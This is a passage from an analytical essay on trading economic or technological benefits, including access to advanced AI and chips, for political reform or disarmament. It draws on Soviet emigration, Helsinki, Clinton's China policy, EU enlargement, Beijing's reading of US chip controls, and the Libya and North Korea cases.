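People disagree about what these numbers show. Freedman argues that Soviet leaders let Jews emigrate mainly to improve relations with Washington. In a later encyclopedia article, *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, he says emigration soared whenever Moscow wanted trade benefits, as in 1978–79 and after 1989. But a Los Angeles Times opinion piece (1988) concluded that the amendment had failed and had probably caused the low figures of 1975–77 and 1980–86. Heitman's *Soviet Jewish Emigration at a Crossroads* attributes the final surge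 to Gorbachev's reforms, which both allowed people to leave and produced the disorder they were fleeing.

The amendment by itself can't explain most of the changes in emigration. Emigration jumped from about 200 a month to 3,000 a month in late 1971, soon after Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing raised the prospect of a Chinese-American alliance. It fell by two-fifths in 1974, before the amendment took effect, when the aftermath of a war had made Israel less attractive. It peaked in 1979 and collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan, while the same law remained in force. Emigration seems to have followed the overall relationship with Washington, and tariffs were only a small part of that.

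West Germany offers a useful comparison because it sought exit visas for ethnic Germans without issuing a public ultimatum or announcing quotas on Moscow's behalf. By Freedman's figures, ethnic German emigration rose from 4,487 in 1973 to 9,791 in 1976, while Jewish emigration fell by more than half. Moscow got its reward, as Soviet trade with West Germany grew nearly eightfold over the 1970s.

All this bargaining was over a concession that did not threaten Soviet rule. Letting discontented people leave may even have made the country easier to govern. The United States was also slow to honor its side. Russians could emigrate freely by the early 1990s, but Congress did not lift the amendment for Russia until December 2012, in a law that also imposed new human rights sanctions on Russian officials.

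### Borders for human rights

Soviet leaders badly wanted the West to accept the borders the Second World War had left in Europe. On August 1, 1975, the United States, Canada and 33 European states, including the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act. They declared Europe's frontiers inviolable but allowed peaceful changes by agreement. In return, the communist governments promised to respect human rights and to make it easier for families to reunite and for people and information to cross borders.

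The Act was not a treaty, and nobody could enforce it. Dobrynin later recalled that Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko had reassured doubters in the Politburo that they would remain masters in their own house. In the formula's terms, Moscow got R at once and thought C was close to zero.

It had underestimated C. The Soviet government published the text, and in May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to report violations. Dissidents in Czechoslovakia and Poland made similar use of the promises. The signatory governments also met every few years to review compliance, so the reports had an official audience. Freedman, writing in 1982, found it ironic that an agreement meant to secure Soviet control of Eastern Europe had increased dissent there.

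For more than a decade, the dissidents were no match for the police. The police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and the Moscow group disbanded in 1982 with most of its members in prison, in internal exile or abroad. The dissidents' networks mattered later, after Gorbachev stopped suppressing them. Helsinki is therefore the best precedent for getting more reform from a bargain than the rulers intended to concede, but it worked because they misjudged what their concessions would lead to. Chinese officials know this history and are unlikely to regard human rights clauses as harmless.

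### Clinton's ultimatum to China

On May 28, 1993, President Clinton renewed China's most-favored-nation status for one year and said the next renewal would depend on "significant progress" on human rights. *Statement on Most-Favored-Nation Trade Status for China* (Clinton, 1993) lists the areas he would examine, including the release of people imprisoned for peacefully expressing their beliefs, the protection of Tibet's religion and culture, and compliance with an agreement on prison labor.

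A year later Clinton announced that China had not made enough progress, but he renewed its trade status anyway and ended the link to human rights. According to *The President's News Conference* (Clinton, 1994), China had resolved the outstanding emigration cases, signed a memorandum on prison labor, freed some prominent dissidents and provided information about Tibetan prisoners, but it was still arresting peaceful critics and repressing Tibetan religion. This record fits the compliance condition well, because China made concessions that did the Party little harm and refused to loosen the Party's control.

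Clinton said he gave up the policy because no other country had joined it and no government likes to look as if it is acting under foreign orders. He also noted that exports to China supported more than 150,000 American jobs. The Independent reported that American business had pressed him to renew.

Beijing knew about those jobs too, so it had reason to doubt Clinton's threat. If losing normal tariffs would have cost China $10 billion a year, but its leaders saw only a 20 percent chance that Clinton would go through with it, their expected loss was $2 billion a year, and they could reduce even that by releasing a few prisoners. Clinton's demand for "significant progress" was also too vague for them to be sure how much would satisfy him. The episode is better evidence that the threat was weak than that no threat could have worked. Still, it is hard to believe that the Party would have risked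 its monopoly on power to keep normal tariffs four years after Tiananmen, even under a firm threat.

### Joining the European Union

The European Union made the most successful offer of this kind. At Copenhagen in June 1993, its leaders promised that the formerly communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe could join if they met certain conditions, now known as the Copenhagen criteria. A candidate needed stable democratic institutions, the rule of law, and protection for human rights and minorities. It also needed a market economy that could withstand competition, and the ability to apply EU law. Ten of these countries joined in 2004 and 2007.

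*Governance by conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2004) compared many countries and policy areas and found that the EU's incentives were the best explanation for governments' reforms, which persuasion alone could not explain. The EU was most effective when its offer was credible and complying caused governments few problems at home. Before it offered membership, its influence was limited and uneven.

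Slovakia is the case that looks most like regime change. Its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, harassed the opposition and used the secret service against his rivals. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first group of countries invited to negotiate, on political grounds. Mečiar did not reform. In September 1998 his party narrowly came first in the election, but a broad coalition of opponents won enough seats to replace him, and Slovakia joined the EU in 2004 along with its neighbors. For Mečiar the cost of complying was probably his job, so he turned the offer down. Slovak voters could accept it over his head because the country still had real elections. (They had domestic reasons to be rid of him as well.)

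Turkey shows what happens when the promise of EU membership fades. The country became an official candidate in 1999. The party of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, which won power in 2002, already wanted some of the reforms the EU asked for, because they would weaken the generals and judges who had long controlled Turkish politics. Turkey reformed quickly and began membership talks in 2005.

But the EU called its membership talks with Turkey "open-ended", and France and Austria said they would hold referendums before admitting it. In surveys between 2005 and 2010, 55 to 59 percent of EU citizens opposed Turkish membership, and most of these opponents would have objected even if Turkey met the conditions. Disputes over Cyprus froze about half of the negotiating chapters. If the chance of entry falls from 70 percent to 10, the expected value of even an enormous reward falls by six-sevenths. Reform slowed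 after 2005 and later reversed, and in 2018 EU governments declared that the talks had come to a standstill. In March 2025 the police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's strongest rival. Erdoğan might have turned authoritarian anyway once he had beaten the generals, but by then the EU could offer him little in return for restraint.

Macedonia had even more reason to feel cheated. The European Commission repeatedly recommended starting membership talks, but Greece blocked them because of the country's name. In 2019 the country became North Macedonia to satisfy Greece. France then blocked the talks, and later Bulgaria did too.

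Hungary joined the EU in 2004, and from 2010 Viktor Orbán used a two-thirds majority in parliament to rewrite the constitution, fill the courts and other public bodies with loyalists, and tilt the media and the electoral system toward his party. Because Hungary was already a member, the EU could no longer threaten to keep it out. Suspending its voting rights would have required every other member to agree that it had breached the EU's values, and Poland's government, which was doing similar things, was ready to object. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier note that the EU did better on narrow points where ordinary EU law applied. For example, Hungary backed down over forcing judges into early retirement, but most of the judges got compensation instead of their old jobs.

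From 2022 the EU also withheld billions of euros from Hungary. In December 2023 it released about 10 billion, citing court reforms, just before a summit at which Orbán could have vetoed membership talks with Ukraine. Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, who had promised to recover the frozen money. As in Slovakia, the pressure helped a challenger more than it persuaded the incumbent.

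### What an offer of AI would need

If Amodei is right about how much growth powerful AI could bring, R could be far larger for an offer of advanced AI than for lower tariffs or even EU membership. This is the best reason to doubt that the record settles the matter. But R counts only what China could not get without the deal, and with Chinese labs a few months behind, access to models would provide only a few months of progress. Given the gap in compute, chips would be worth more to China than models.

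The threat to withhold AI is also less credible than it looks. Trump has already agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China without political conditions, and Beijing has little reason to reform in exchange for technology it may later be able to buy. The more humane the benefit, the harder it is to withhold. A coalition that kept a cancer treatment from 1.4 billion people until their government held elections would face outrage at home, and Beijing would expect it to give in.

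The promise of continued access is the harder problem, because a lasting lead makes it less believable. A coalition far ahead of China would need little from Beijing and could end access without losing much. Presidents also change, and Congress can rewrite a deal, as Moscow found in 1974. If an AI benefit were worth 10 units a year to the Party for ten years, guaranteed delivery would make it worth 100 in total. With a 20 percent chance at the start of each year after the first that Washington ends it permanently, the expected total falls to about 45. The true value might be even lower, because a country that had come to rely on American AI to run its hospitals and factories would be worse off after a cutoff than if it had never started using it.

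The Party could not easily reverse political reforms. Moscow was able to cut Jewish emigration from 51,000 people in one year to fewer than 3,000 three years later, but a ruling party that has legalized its opponents and freed the press can undo those changes only by a crackdown, which might fail. The coalition, however, could quickly end China's access to technology. The Party would also have to trust the coalition not to undermine it once it had complied.

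The coalition could make its side of a trade more credible by delivering technology it can't take back, such as model weights copied to Chinese servers, or chips, which keep working for years after a sale. But it would have less leverage afterward, and reforms can be undone once a country has its reward, as happened in Hungary. The EU had some success with smaller exchanges. When it made the start of Croatia's membership talks depend on help in catching a general wanted for war crimes, Croatia cooperated. Washington could similarly release chips in installments, each in return for a specific step, so that neither side had to trust the other very much.

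Installments work less well for large steps, since there is no obvious way to give up a monopoly on power gradually. The EU made its biggest promise believable by sharing control with new members, who get a vote and whom the others have no procedure for expelling. The equivalent for AI would be to give China a seat on the body that ran the coalition's data centers and a right to a share of the computing power. That might persuade Beijing that the benefit would last, but the coalition would no longer have a lasting lead.

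An AI bargain therefore looks most promising where the EU's bargain worked, in countries with contested elections or with leaders who already want some of the reforms. Amodei expects the coalition to persuade other countries to join before its worst adversaries, and the offer could do real good in those other countries. An opposition candidate in a half-free state could campaign on joining, as Magyar campaigned on the frozen funds. China has no such candidate, but the record suggests that offering AI could win prisoner releases, exit visas, safety inspections or restraint abroad from its present rulers, and perhaps a good deal of each.

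Washington could test part of this on a small scale by offering a stated number of chips, in installments, for the release of named political prisoners, and then raising both the reward and the demand. If Beijing accepted the early exchanges but refused to allow a free press or legal opposition parties for any amount of computing power, that would be strong evidence that access to technology cannot be traded for political reform. If even one autocracy without competitive elections agreed to such reforms in exchange for computing power, and kept to the agreement, that would be strong evidence that the trade is possible.

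## How Beijing reads American technology restrictions

Any deal over AI depends on Chinese leaders believing that Washington will leave them in power if they comply. If they see every American policy as part of a plan to overthrow them, both the entente strategy and coexistence become much harder. The strategy of exhaustion doesn't depend on their trust, but it works best if they blame their own system for falling behind, and Party leaders since Mao have more often blamed foreign enemies.

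### Peaceful evolution

In 1957 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called communist rule in China "a passing and not a perpetual phase" and said the United States should help it to pass. He later spoke of peaceful change inside communist countries. In November 1959 Mao circulated some of Dulles's speeches to senior colleagues and warned that the Americans hoped to corrupt communist states from within. The Party still calls this strategy "peaceful evolution". It is close to what Kennan called "gradual mellowing", but seen from the viewpoint of the governments that were meant to change.

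The fear faded in the 1970s and 1980s, when China and the United States cooperated against the Soviet Union. Doshi (2021), in *The long game*, dates its return using a large collection of Party memoirs, biographies and official records. He argues that the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, all between 1989 and 1991, sharply raised Beijing's estimate of the American threat. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Rush Doshi's "The Long Game"*, he links the protests to an ideological threat, the war to a military one and the collapse to a geopolitical one. Beijing then quietly began working to weaken America's power over China.

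Washington did not think it had become China's enemy. Weeks after the Tiananmen massacre, President George H. W. Bush secretly sent his national security adviser to Beijing to save the relationship. But that November Deng Xiaoping said Western countries were waging "a third world war without gunsmoke" to turn socialist countries capitalist. The Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses to show how decisive a technological lead can be, also helped persuade Beijing to prepare against the United States.

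### Xi's lesson from Moscow

Xi Jinping gave his explanation of the Soviet collapse to Party officials in Guangdong in December 2012, weeks after he took power. Buckley (2013), in *Vows of Change in China Belie Private Warning*, reported that Xi publicly presented himself as a bold reformer but privately blamed the collapse on political rot, ideological heresy and a disloyal army. In a leaked passage translated in MCLC's *Xi Jinping's leaked speech*, Xi said the August 1991 coup plotters failed because the Soviet Party no longer had the means to use force.

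Xi Jinping repeated the lesson to the Central Committee in January 2013, in a closed speech that the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal published six years later. According to the translation in Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019), he said that repudiating Lenin and Stalin had confused Soviet communists and deprived their party of control over the army, and that the party then "scattered like a flock of frightened beasts". He did not mention the arms race, Western embargoes or Soviet backwardness in computing. He said China's economic reforms had perhaps spared it a similar crisis.

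A leader who holds this theory will respond to foreign pressure by tightening ideological control and checking his generals' loyalty, not by reforming as Gorbachev did.

Xi also prepared the Party to be behind the West for a long time. He told the Central Committee to be objective about the West's lasting advantages in economics, technology and military power, and to expect critics to use those advantages as an argument against socialism. He quoted Deng's warning that building socialism could take tens of generations. A movement that expects its work to take centuries can tolerate a lot of frustration, even if Kennan was right that no messianic movement can face it forever.

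### Document No. 9

In April 2013 the Party's General Office sent officials a secret notice, known as Document No. 9, warning them about seven ideas, including constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society and independent journalism. In ChinaFile's translation, *Document 9*, the General Office accuses "Western anti-China forces" of working with Chinese dissidents. It warns that as long as the Party keeps its leadership and its brand of socialism, these forces will keep trying to Westernize China, split it and start a "color revolution", a popular uprising like those that toppled governments in Georgia and Ukraine.

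On this account, the West is hostile to the Party because of what it is, and the Party's conduct abroad makes hardly any difference. The General Office counted embassies, foreign media and charities among the channels of infiltration. Li Shenming, a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, similarly blames a "fifth column" inside the Soviet Union for spreading Western values, and warns that the West also infiltrates China through cultural and economic exchange (Li, in *The Fundamental Reasons, Lessons, and Insights*). Beijing can therefore see both Clinton's trade policy and Trump's chip controls as attacks.

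One sentence in Document No. 9 gives some support to the case for a lasting lead. In it, the Party's General Office admitted that the West's long dominance in economics, military affairs, science and technology made Western claims about universal values more persuasive. So the Party worries that foreign success will win people over, but its response was to tighten control of the media and the internet.

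The document appears to be genuine. ChinaFile's editors are confident that it is, and the authorities had the journalist Gao Yu confess on television to leaking a secret paper that Washington Examiner's *Forbidden Thoughts* identifies as Document No. 9. But not everyone in the establishment agreed with it. Yang Tianshi, a scholar who advised the government, wrote that it wrongly attributed people's legitimate calls for reform to hostile forces, Boehler reports in *Party's attempt to crack whip comes under fire*.

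### Political security first

In April 2014 Xi announced a "comprehensive national security concept" covering eleven fields, from territory and the economy to culture and nuclear materials. The list has since grown to about twenty and includes AI. Political security comes first, and official textbooks define its core as the security of the regime and the political system. So when Chinese officials talk about national security, they mean protecting the Party from Chinese citizens as well as protecting the country from foreigners, which is what American officials usually mean by the term.

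The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues that regime security drives much of what Xi does. She describes his approach as preventive, meaning that the state should remove threats before they grow. In *China's Response to American-led "Containment and Suppression"*, Hass (2023) writes that, as a result, Xi has purged rivals, clamped down on parts of the economy and foreign businesses, and warned the public about infiltration. Hass adds that this preoccupation also affects China's dealings with other countries.

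In a white paper of May 2025, the Chinese government (2025) put its concept of national security into diplomatic language, opposing "overstretching the concept of national security" and promising to rely on its own strength. The objection is aimed at countries such as the United States that restrict trade on security grounds, although China also stretches the concept by applying it to twenty fields. In *Sources of instability*, von Sydow (2025) finds the paper more specific about foreign threats than domestic ones and detects an underlying worry about stability at home.

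### Chip controls as containment

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The administration imposed the first sweeping chip controls in October. In March 2023 Xi told delegates at an annual political meeting that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China", as RTHK (2023) reported. Chinese leaders rarely name the United States so bluntly in public. Xi was referring to alliances and trade as well as chips, but Sullivan's words had made Xi's accusation easier to believe.

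Officials now respond to each new restriction in much the same terms. When Washington tightened its rules on chips abroad in November 2026, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called this "typical economic coercion" and repeated the white paper's complaint that the United States overstretches the concept of national security (*US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026)).

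These replies are about China's development. Guo did not accuse Washington of withholding chips to overthrow the Party. This matters for a deal because a government that thinks its rival wants to slow it down can bargain over how much, but has little to discuss if it thinks the rival wants to destroy it. Still, slowing the country's development and threatening the Party's survival are hard to separate for a party that rests its rule partly on national strength.

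Beijing's main practical response is self-reliance. The Party's guidelines for the five-year plan that began in 2026 call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other technologies that foreigners could withhold. In 2023, Hass concluded that Beijing was trying to reduce American pressure in the short run so it could prepare for worse relations later.

Beijing has also declined some of what Washington offered. MEXC reported that after meeting Xi in 2026, Trump told reporters China had not bought Nvidia's H200 chips because it "chose not to" and wanted to develop its own. Protecting Huawei's sales would be reason enough to refuse them. Still, the refusal hurts Chinese labs, and it makes most sense if Beijing expects Washington to cut off the supply again.

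### The reaction to Amodei's slowdown plan

Early in September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. On September 9, China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations were further proof that Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power. The ministry's statement, carried in Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), also noted that some American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry made the hegemony charge three days before Amodei published his essay on slowing AI down, although Stan presented the charge as Beijing's answer to that essay.

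The foreign ministry's response to Amodei on September 14 was fairly restrained. Guo said that everyone should work together on AI and that "confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt efforts to govern it, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook".

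People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, found Amodei's position contradictory because he wanted China's cooperation on pacing AI but also wanted to restrict its access to chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting his company from cheaper Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, argued that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its value.

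Xiang's objection is serious. Amodei had written that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", which he called the most important period for AI. That would leave China in something close to the second-place position that Goldstein and Salib expect Beijing to refuse. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described Beijing's question to the Associated Press: if Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

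Amodei's January essay had a friendlier reception in Chinese technology media, even though that was where he proposed to degrade autocracies from the inside. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how an influential WeChat account earnestly summarized it the next day. By September at least one Chinese engineer had lost any such sympathy. Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) translates a popular post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wanted the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He was writing on his own blog and joked about the censors, so he was probably not repeating an official line.

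### Would American restraint change anything?

People who favor pressure argue that the Party will assume the worst whatever Washington does. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security at Anthropic, told a Senate hearing that the Party "does not seek complementarity or coexistence" (Chhabra (2025)). Document No. 9 is good evidence that the Party assumes the worst regardless, because the General Office wrote it nine years before the major chip controls, when the United States was still trying to engage China. Reassurance has also had little visible effect. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said in May 2022 that the United States did not seek to transform China's political system, and ten months later Xi accused the United States of containment.

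But Washington imposed the chip controls between those two speeches, so we can't tell how Xi would have responded to Blinken's promise alone. He may have ignored the promise because the controls seemed to contradict it.

Opponents argue that open talk of regime change helps Chinese hard-liners and ruins the chance of a deal. This assumes that Chinese elites disagree enough for foreign statements to matter, and some evidence suggests they do. Yang criticized Document No. 9. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) argued for practical cooperation days before she criticized Amodei. Semafor's *Prominent Chinese scholar signals optimism over Trump-Xi summit* (2026) describes an essay in which Da Wei, a leading expert on America, wrote that Beijing had grown more confident about managing competition. A former head of the CIA's China analysis thought Beijing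 had probably approved the essay.

There is less evidence that hostile talk from abroad has decided any of these arguments. Xi still agreed to an AI safety channel less than two weeks after the attacks on Amodei, though Amodei does not speak for the American government. Even in its statement about hegemony, the commerce ministry offered talks on equal terms.

Both sides could be partly right, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is an 80 percent chance that Washington wants the Party gone. If a government that wanted this would promise noninterference 70 percent of the time, and one that did not would promise it 90 percent of the time, a promise should lower the leaders' estimate only to about 76 percent. If the hostile government would loosen its chip controls 10 percent of the time and the non-hostile one 40 percent, loosening them should lower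 the estimate from 80 to 50 percent. If the hostile government would openly call for regime change 20 percent of the time and the non-hostile one 1 percent, such a call should raise the estimate from 80 to about 99 percent.

The two sides disagree about how certain China's leaders are that Washington wants the Party gone. If the leaders have substantial doubt, friendly words achieve little, actions that require Washington to give something up achieve more, and hostile words do real harm. But if they are already 99 percent sure, loosening the controls lowers their estimate only to 96 percent, and they learn almost nothing new from a call for regime change.

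Doshi's history suggests that Beijing's estimate of the threat can change substantially, since it rose sharply within three years. But he attributes the change to events, not American speeches. He also thinks China became bolder after 2008 because American power seemed to be declining, which supports the fear that restraint would look like weakness. A reviewer in Lawfare draws the opposite lesson from his evidence, arguing that the tough response Doshi recommends could end in tragedy if insecurity drove Beijing's strategy in the first place.

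### Public statements and private belief

Governments choose their public words for effect. Von Sydow describes Chinese white papers as communication tools that signal priorities. Ministries repeat stock phrases such as "overstretching national security" so often that readers learn little from each new use. A Chinese official who privately saw the chip controls as ordinary economic rivalry would still have good reason to call them containment, because the word could win sympathy abroad and excuse failures at home.

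The internal texts are better evidence. In 2012 and 2013, Xi and the General Office expressed more fear in private than Xi did in public. If the fear were only propaganda, one would expect the opposite. Hass also reports that a senior Chinese scholar whom policymakers regularly consult described a feeling in Beijing of being under hostile pressure.

Even in his private speeches, though, Xi was trying to discipline officials he considered corrupt and faithless, and a foreign threat was useful for that. Nobody outside the Party knows how its editors changed the January 2013 speech before they published it. The leaked texts are also more than a decade old, and no comparable one on AI or the chip controls has become public. It is therefore safe to say that Xi fears foreign subversion, but much less certain that he sees the chip controls mainly as an attempt to bring down the Party.

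Records of the Politburo's discussions of the October 2022 export controls could settle that question. Without them, the best test would be for Washington to ease one important control, publicly promise to leave China's political system alone, and keep both commitments for several years. If Beijing then offered nothing in return and kept treating every American policy as subversion, the argument that restraint achieves nothing would be much stronger.

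## Libya, North Korea and the effect of regime-change aims on disarmament deals

Reassuring Beijing is especially hard for an American government that actually hopes the Communist Party will fall. Coexistence, mutual restraint and Amodei's plan to coordinate with Beijing on the pace of AI all depend on that reassurance, because each requires an agreement with the Party.

Libya, the closest precedent, gave up its nuclear weapons program in 2003 after American and British negotiators assured its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, that they were not trying to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States and Britain helped overthrow him, and North Korea has cited the case as an argument against disarmament ever since.

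### Why a threat needs a promise

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1966 that every threat has to contain a promise. Someone who says "One more step and I shoot" implies that he will not shoot if the other person stops. If he means to shoot anyway, the other person has no reason to stop. In 2017 hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded a ransom, but after a week only about 300 victims had paid. Pauly (2025) explains in *The Art of Coercion* that many victims doubted they would get their files back.

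A government facing a military threat can reason in much the same way. It should comply when

(d − c) × L > K,

where d is the chance of an attack if it defies the threat, c is the chance of an attack even if it complies, L is what it would lose in an attack, and K is what compliance costs. Suppose L is 100 and K is 40. If d is 70 percent and c is 10 percent, complying is worth 60, so the government should give in. Now suppose the threatening state becomes much stronger. The chance of an attack after defiance rises to 95 percent, but the chance of one after compliance rises to 60 percent, because little would stop the stronger state from coming back with new demands. Complying is then worth only 35, and the government should refuse.

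In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested whether power has both effects. In 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands controlled by Japan. Some participants read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

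Participants found a stronger China's threats more believable and its promises less believable. If China had kept its word to Vietnam, they trusted its promises more, took its threats just as seriously, and were about 13 percent less willing to resist. Extra power still helped China on balance, because its threats gained about twice as much credibility as its promises lost. Superiority therefore doesn't automatically ruin a deal. But these participants were advising on distant islands, while a dictator who disarms may be risking his life.

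Pauly calls the conflict between frightening a rival and reassuring it the "assurance dilemma" and describes several ways to ease it. A ruler may fear that his opponent will keep sanctions in place over some other complaint, so the opponent should tie each punishment to one demand. The ruler may also fear that one of the opponent's allies or a hostile legislature will punish him whatever the negotiators promise, so the negotiators have to keep both under control. If he fears that confessing to a secret program will give his opponent an excuse to attack, negotiators can reduce that fear by showing him privately that they already know about the program.

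### What Libya gave up in 2003

Gaddafi took power in 1969 and began seeking a nuclear weapon the next year. In April 1986, after Libyan-backed terrorists bombed a Berlin nightclub, American aircraft struck targets in Libya, including one of his homes. He concluded that Washington wanted him gone and became more determined to get a bomb. In December 1988, Libyan agents blew up an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The UN imposed sanctions in 1992.

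Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* compares three periods of American pressure. Reagan used force and sanctions to try to bring Gaddafi down, and failed to change his behavior. George H. W. Bush and Clinton got mixed results in the 1990s with UN sanctions and narrower demands. The breakthroughs came after 1998, when Washington and London offered a specific exchange. The UN would suspend its sanctions if Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects for trial, while separate American sanctions would remain until Libya dealt with its weapons programs. Gaddafi suspected a trick, and the UN secretary-general had to assure him in writing that nobody would use the trial "to undermine the Libyan regime". The suspects arrived in the Netherlands in April 1999, and secret talks with the Americans began the next month.

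Gaddafi sought nuclear weapons while staying open to a deal to give up the program. In late 2001 or early 2002, his government paid A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani who ran a black market in nuclear technology, at least $100 million for a plant with ten thousand centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Gaddafi's son Seif approached British intelligence in early 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, and talks on Libya's weapons began in March. Gaddafi worried that the talks were a trick to disarm him before an attack.

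The negotiators handled this fear well. In October 2003 American and British agents took centrifuge parts off a ship bound for Libya, then told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it. Seif later said this discretion had reassured his father. The White House also hid the talks from officials who might have wrecked them, including John Bolton, the State Department's head of arms control, who favored regime change.

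Libya had already shown inspectors its warhead designs when American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein in mid-December. Pauly finds that the capture made Gaddafi hesitate, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, spent half an hour on the telephone calming him down. Vice President Dick Cheney later suggested the opposite, that the capture had frightened Gaddafi into giving up his weapons.

On December 19, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear program, its chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and let inspectors in. By September 2004 everything it had bought from Khan's network had left the country. The United States lifted most of its sanctions that year, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of sponsors of terrorism. Britain and Libya signed a letter in June 2006 promising not to use force against each other's territory or political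 independence, but the United States never made a formal security promise in writing.

Jentleson and Whytock conclude that a deal became possible when regime change was "taken off the table", and call the repeated reassurances "absolutely crucial". They also credit the sanctions, which kept American equipment from Libya's worn-out oil fields, and officials around Gaddafi who wanted foreign investment. Fear of American force also contributed. Washington had given up regime change as a goal but still threatened it if Libya refused a deal. The threat and the promise therefore both gave Gaddafi reasons to agree, although it took months to convince him that Washington had really given up the goal.

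### How the bargain ended

Libyans revolted in February 2011, and Gaddafi sent his army against them. On March 17 the UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and an American-led coalition began bombing two days later. Ifri's *Winning in Libya* (2013) notes that the UN resolutions did not call for regime change, though many of the leaders involved wanted it. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* argues that NATO aimed mainly to overthrow Gaddafi and made the war about six times longer. That estimate depends on a guess about how quickly Gaddafi would have won without NATO's intervention. On October 20, NATO aircraft hit his convoy as he fled Sirte, and rebels found and killed him.

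Judging from memoirs, the 2003 bargain hardly came up in the American debate. President Obama recalled that a few younger staff members warned that attacking Libya might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons. His senior advisers were arguing about an expected massacre. Supporters of the intervention can fairly say that nobody had promised to let Gaddafi kill his own people. But the promise of safety failed during a revolt, when he most needed it. A Chinese leader who fears another Tiananmen would want to know whether the United States would keep its promise during a similar uprising.

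Keeping the program might not have saved Gaddafi. Libya had only nine working centrifuges by 2002, and some scholars doubt that its scientists could ever have built a bomb. But in 2003 its leaders thought they were a few years from a bomb, and by 2011 their enemies might have had to take that possibility seriously.

### Pyongyang and the "Libya model"

On March 22, 2011, three days after the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had coaxed Libya to "disarm itself and then swallowed it up by force". (Pauly quotes these words but dates them to 2018.) The ministry concluded that North Korea had been right to build up its own military strength.

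The argument came up again in spring 2018, when Trump was preparing to meet Kim Jong Un. Bolton, by then his national security adviser, said the administration had in mind the "Libya model" of 2003 and 2004, meaning that North Korea should hand over its weapons quickly and get most of its rewards afterward. Trump talked as if Bolton had meant the war of 2011. He said Kim would stay in power if he made a deal but could expect Libya's fate if he did not, and Vice President Mike Pence repeated the warning. The administration was therefore using Libya both as its model for a deal and as a threat. Choe Son-hui, a vice foreign minister, replied that North Korea had paid a heavy price for its strength "in order not to follow in Libya's footstep".

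Trump canceled the meeting, changed his mind, and met Kim in Singapore that June. He promised unspecified security guarantees, and Kim committed to the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula" without setting a date. They met again in Hanoi in February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex, at Yongbyon, if the UN lifted the sanctions that hurt his economy most. Trump wanted much more than Yongbyon, and they left without an agreement.

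North Korea then wrote its refusal to disarm into law. *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (Bennett, 2026) describes a 2022 law under which the country's nuclear weapons launch automatically if an enemy endangers their command and control. A government that cannot trust foreign promises can try to protect its leader this way, by making an attack on him suicidal. In 2023 North Korea added its nuclear policy to its constitution.

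After the American attacks on Venezuela and Iran in 2026, North Korea repeated that it would not disarm. In June it called its nuclear status "irreversible" and justified its arsenal partly by citing American arms sales to South Korea and Japan, according to AFP's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026). Analysts quoted in Park's *North Korea plays US-China rivalry card to justify ‘irreversible’ nuclear status* (2026) linked the timing to the fighting in Iran, which was dying down. They thought North Korea wanted Chinese and Russian support before the United States turned its attention to Korea. In September a vice foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that the country's nuclear status was permanently fixed, physically and legally, as The Korea Times' *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026) reports.

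### A reason or an excuse?

Gaddafi's overthrow cannot be why North Korea built nuclear weapons. North Korea tested its first in October 2006 and its second in May 2009, while Gaddafi was still in power and on good terms with the West. The first test also came thirteen months after the United States declared, in September 2005, that it had "no intention to attack or invade" North Korea.

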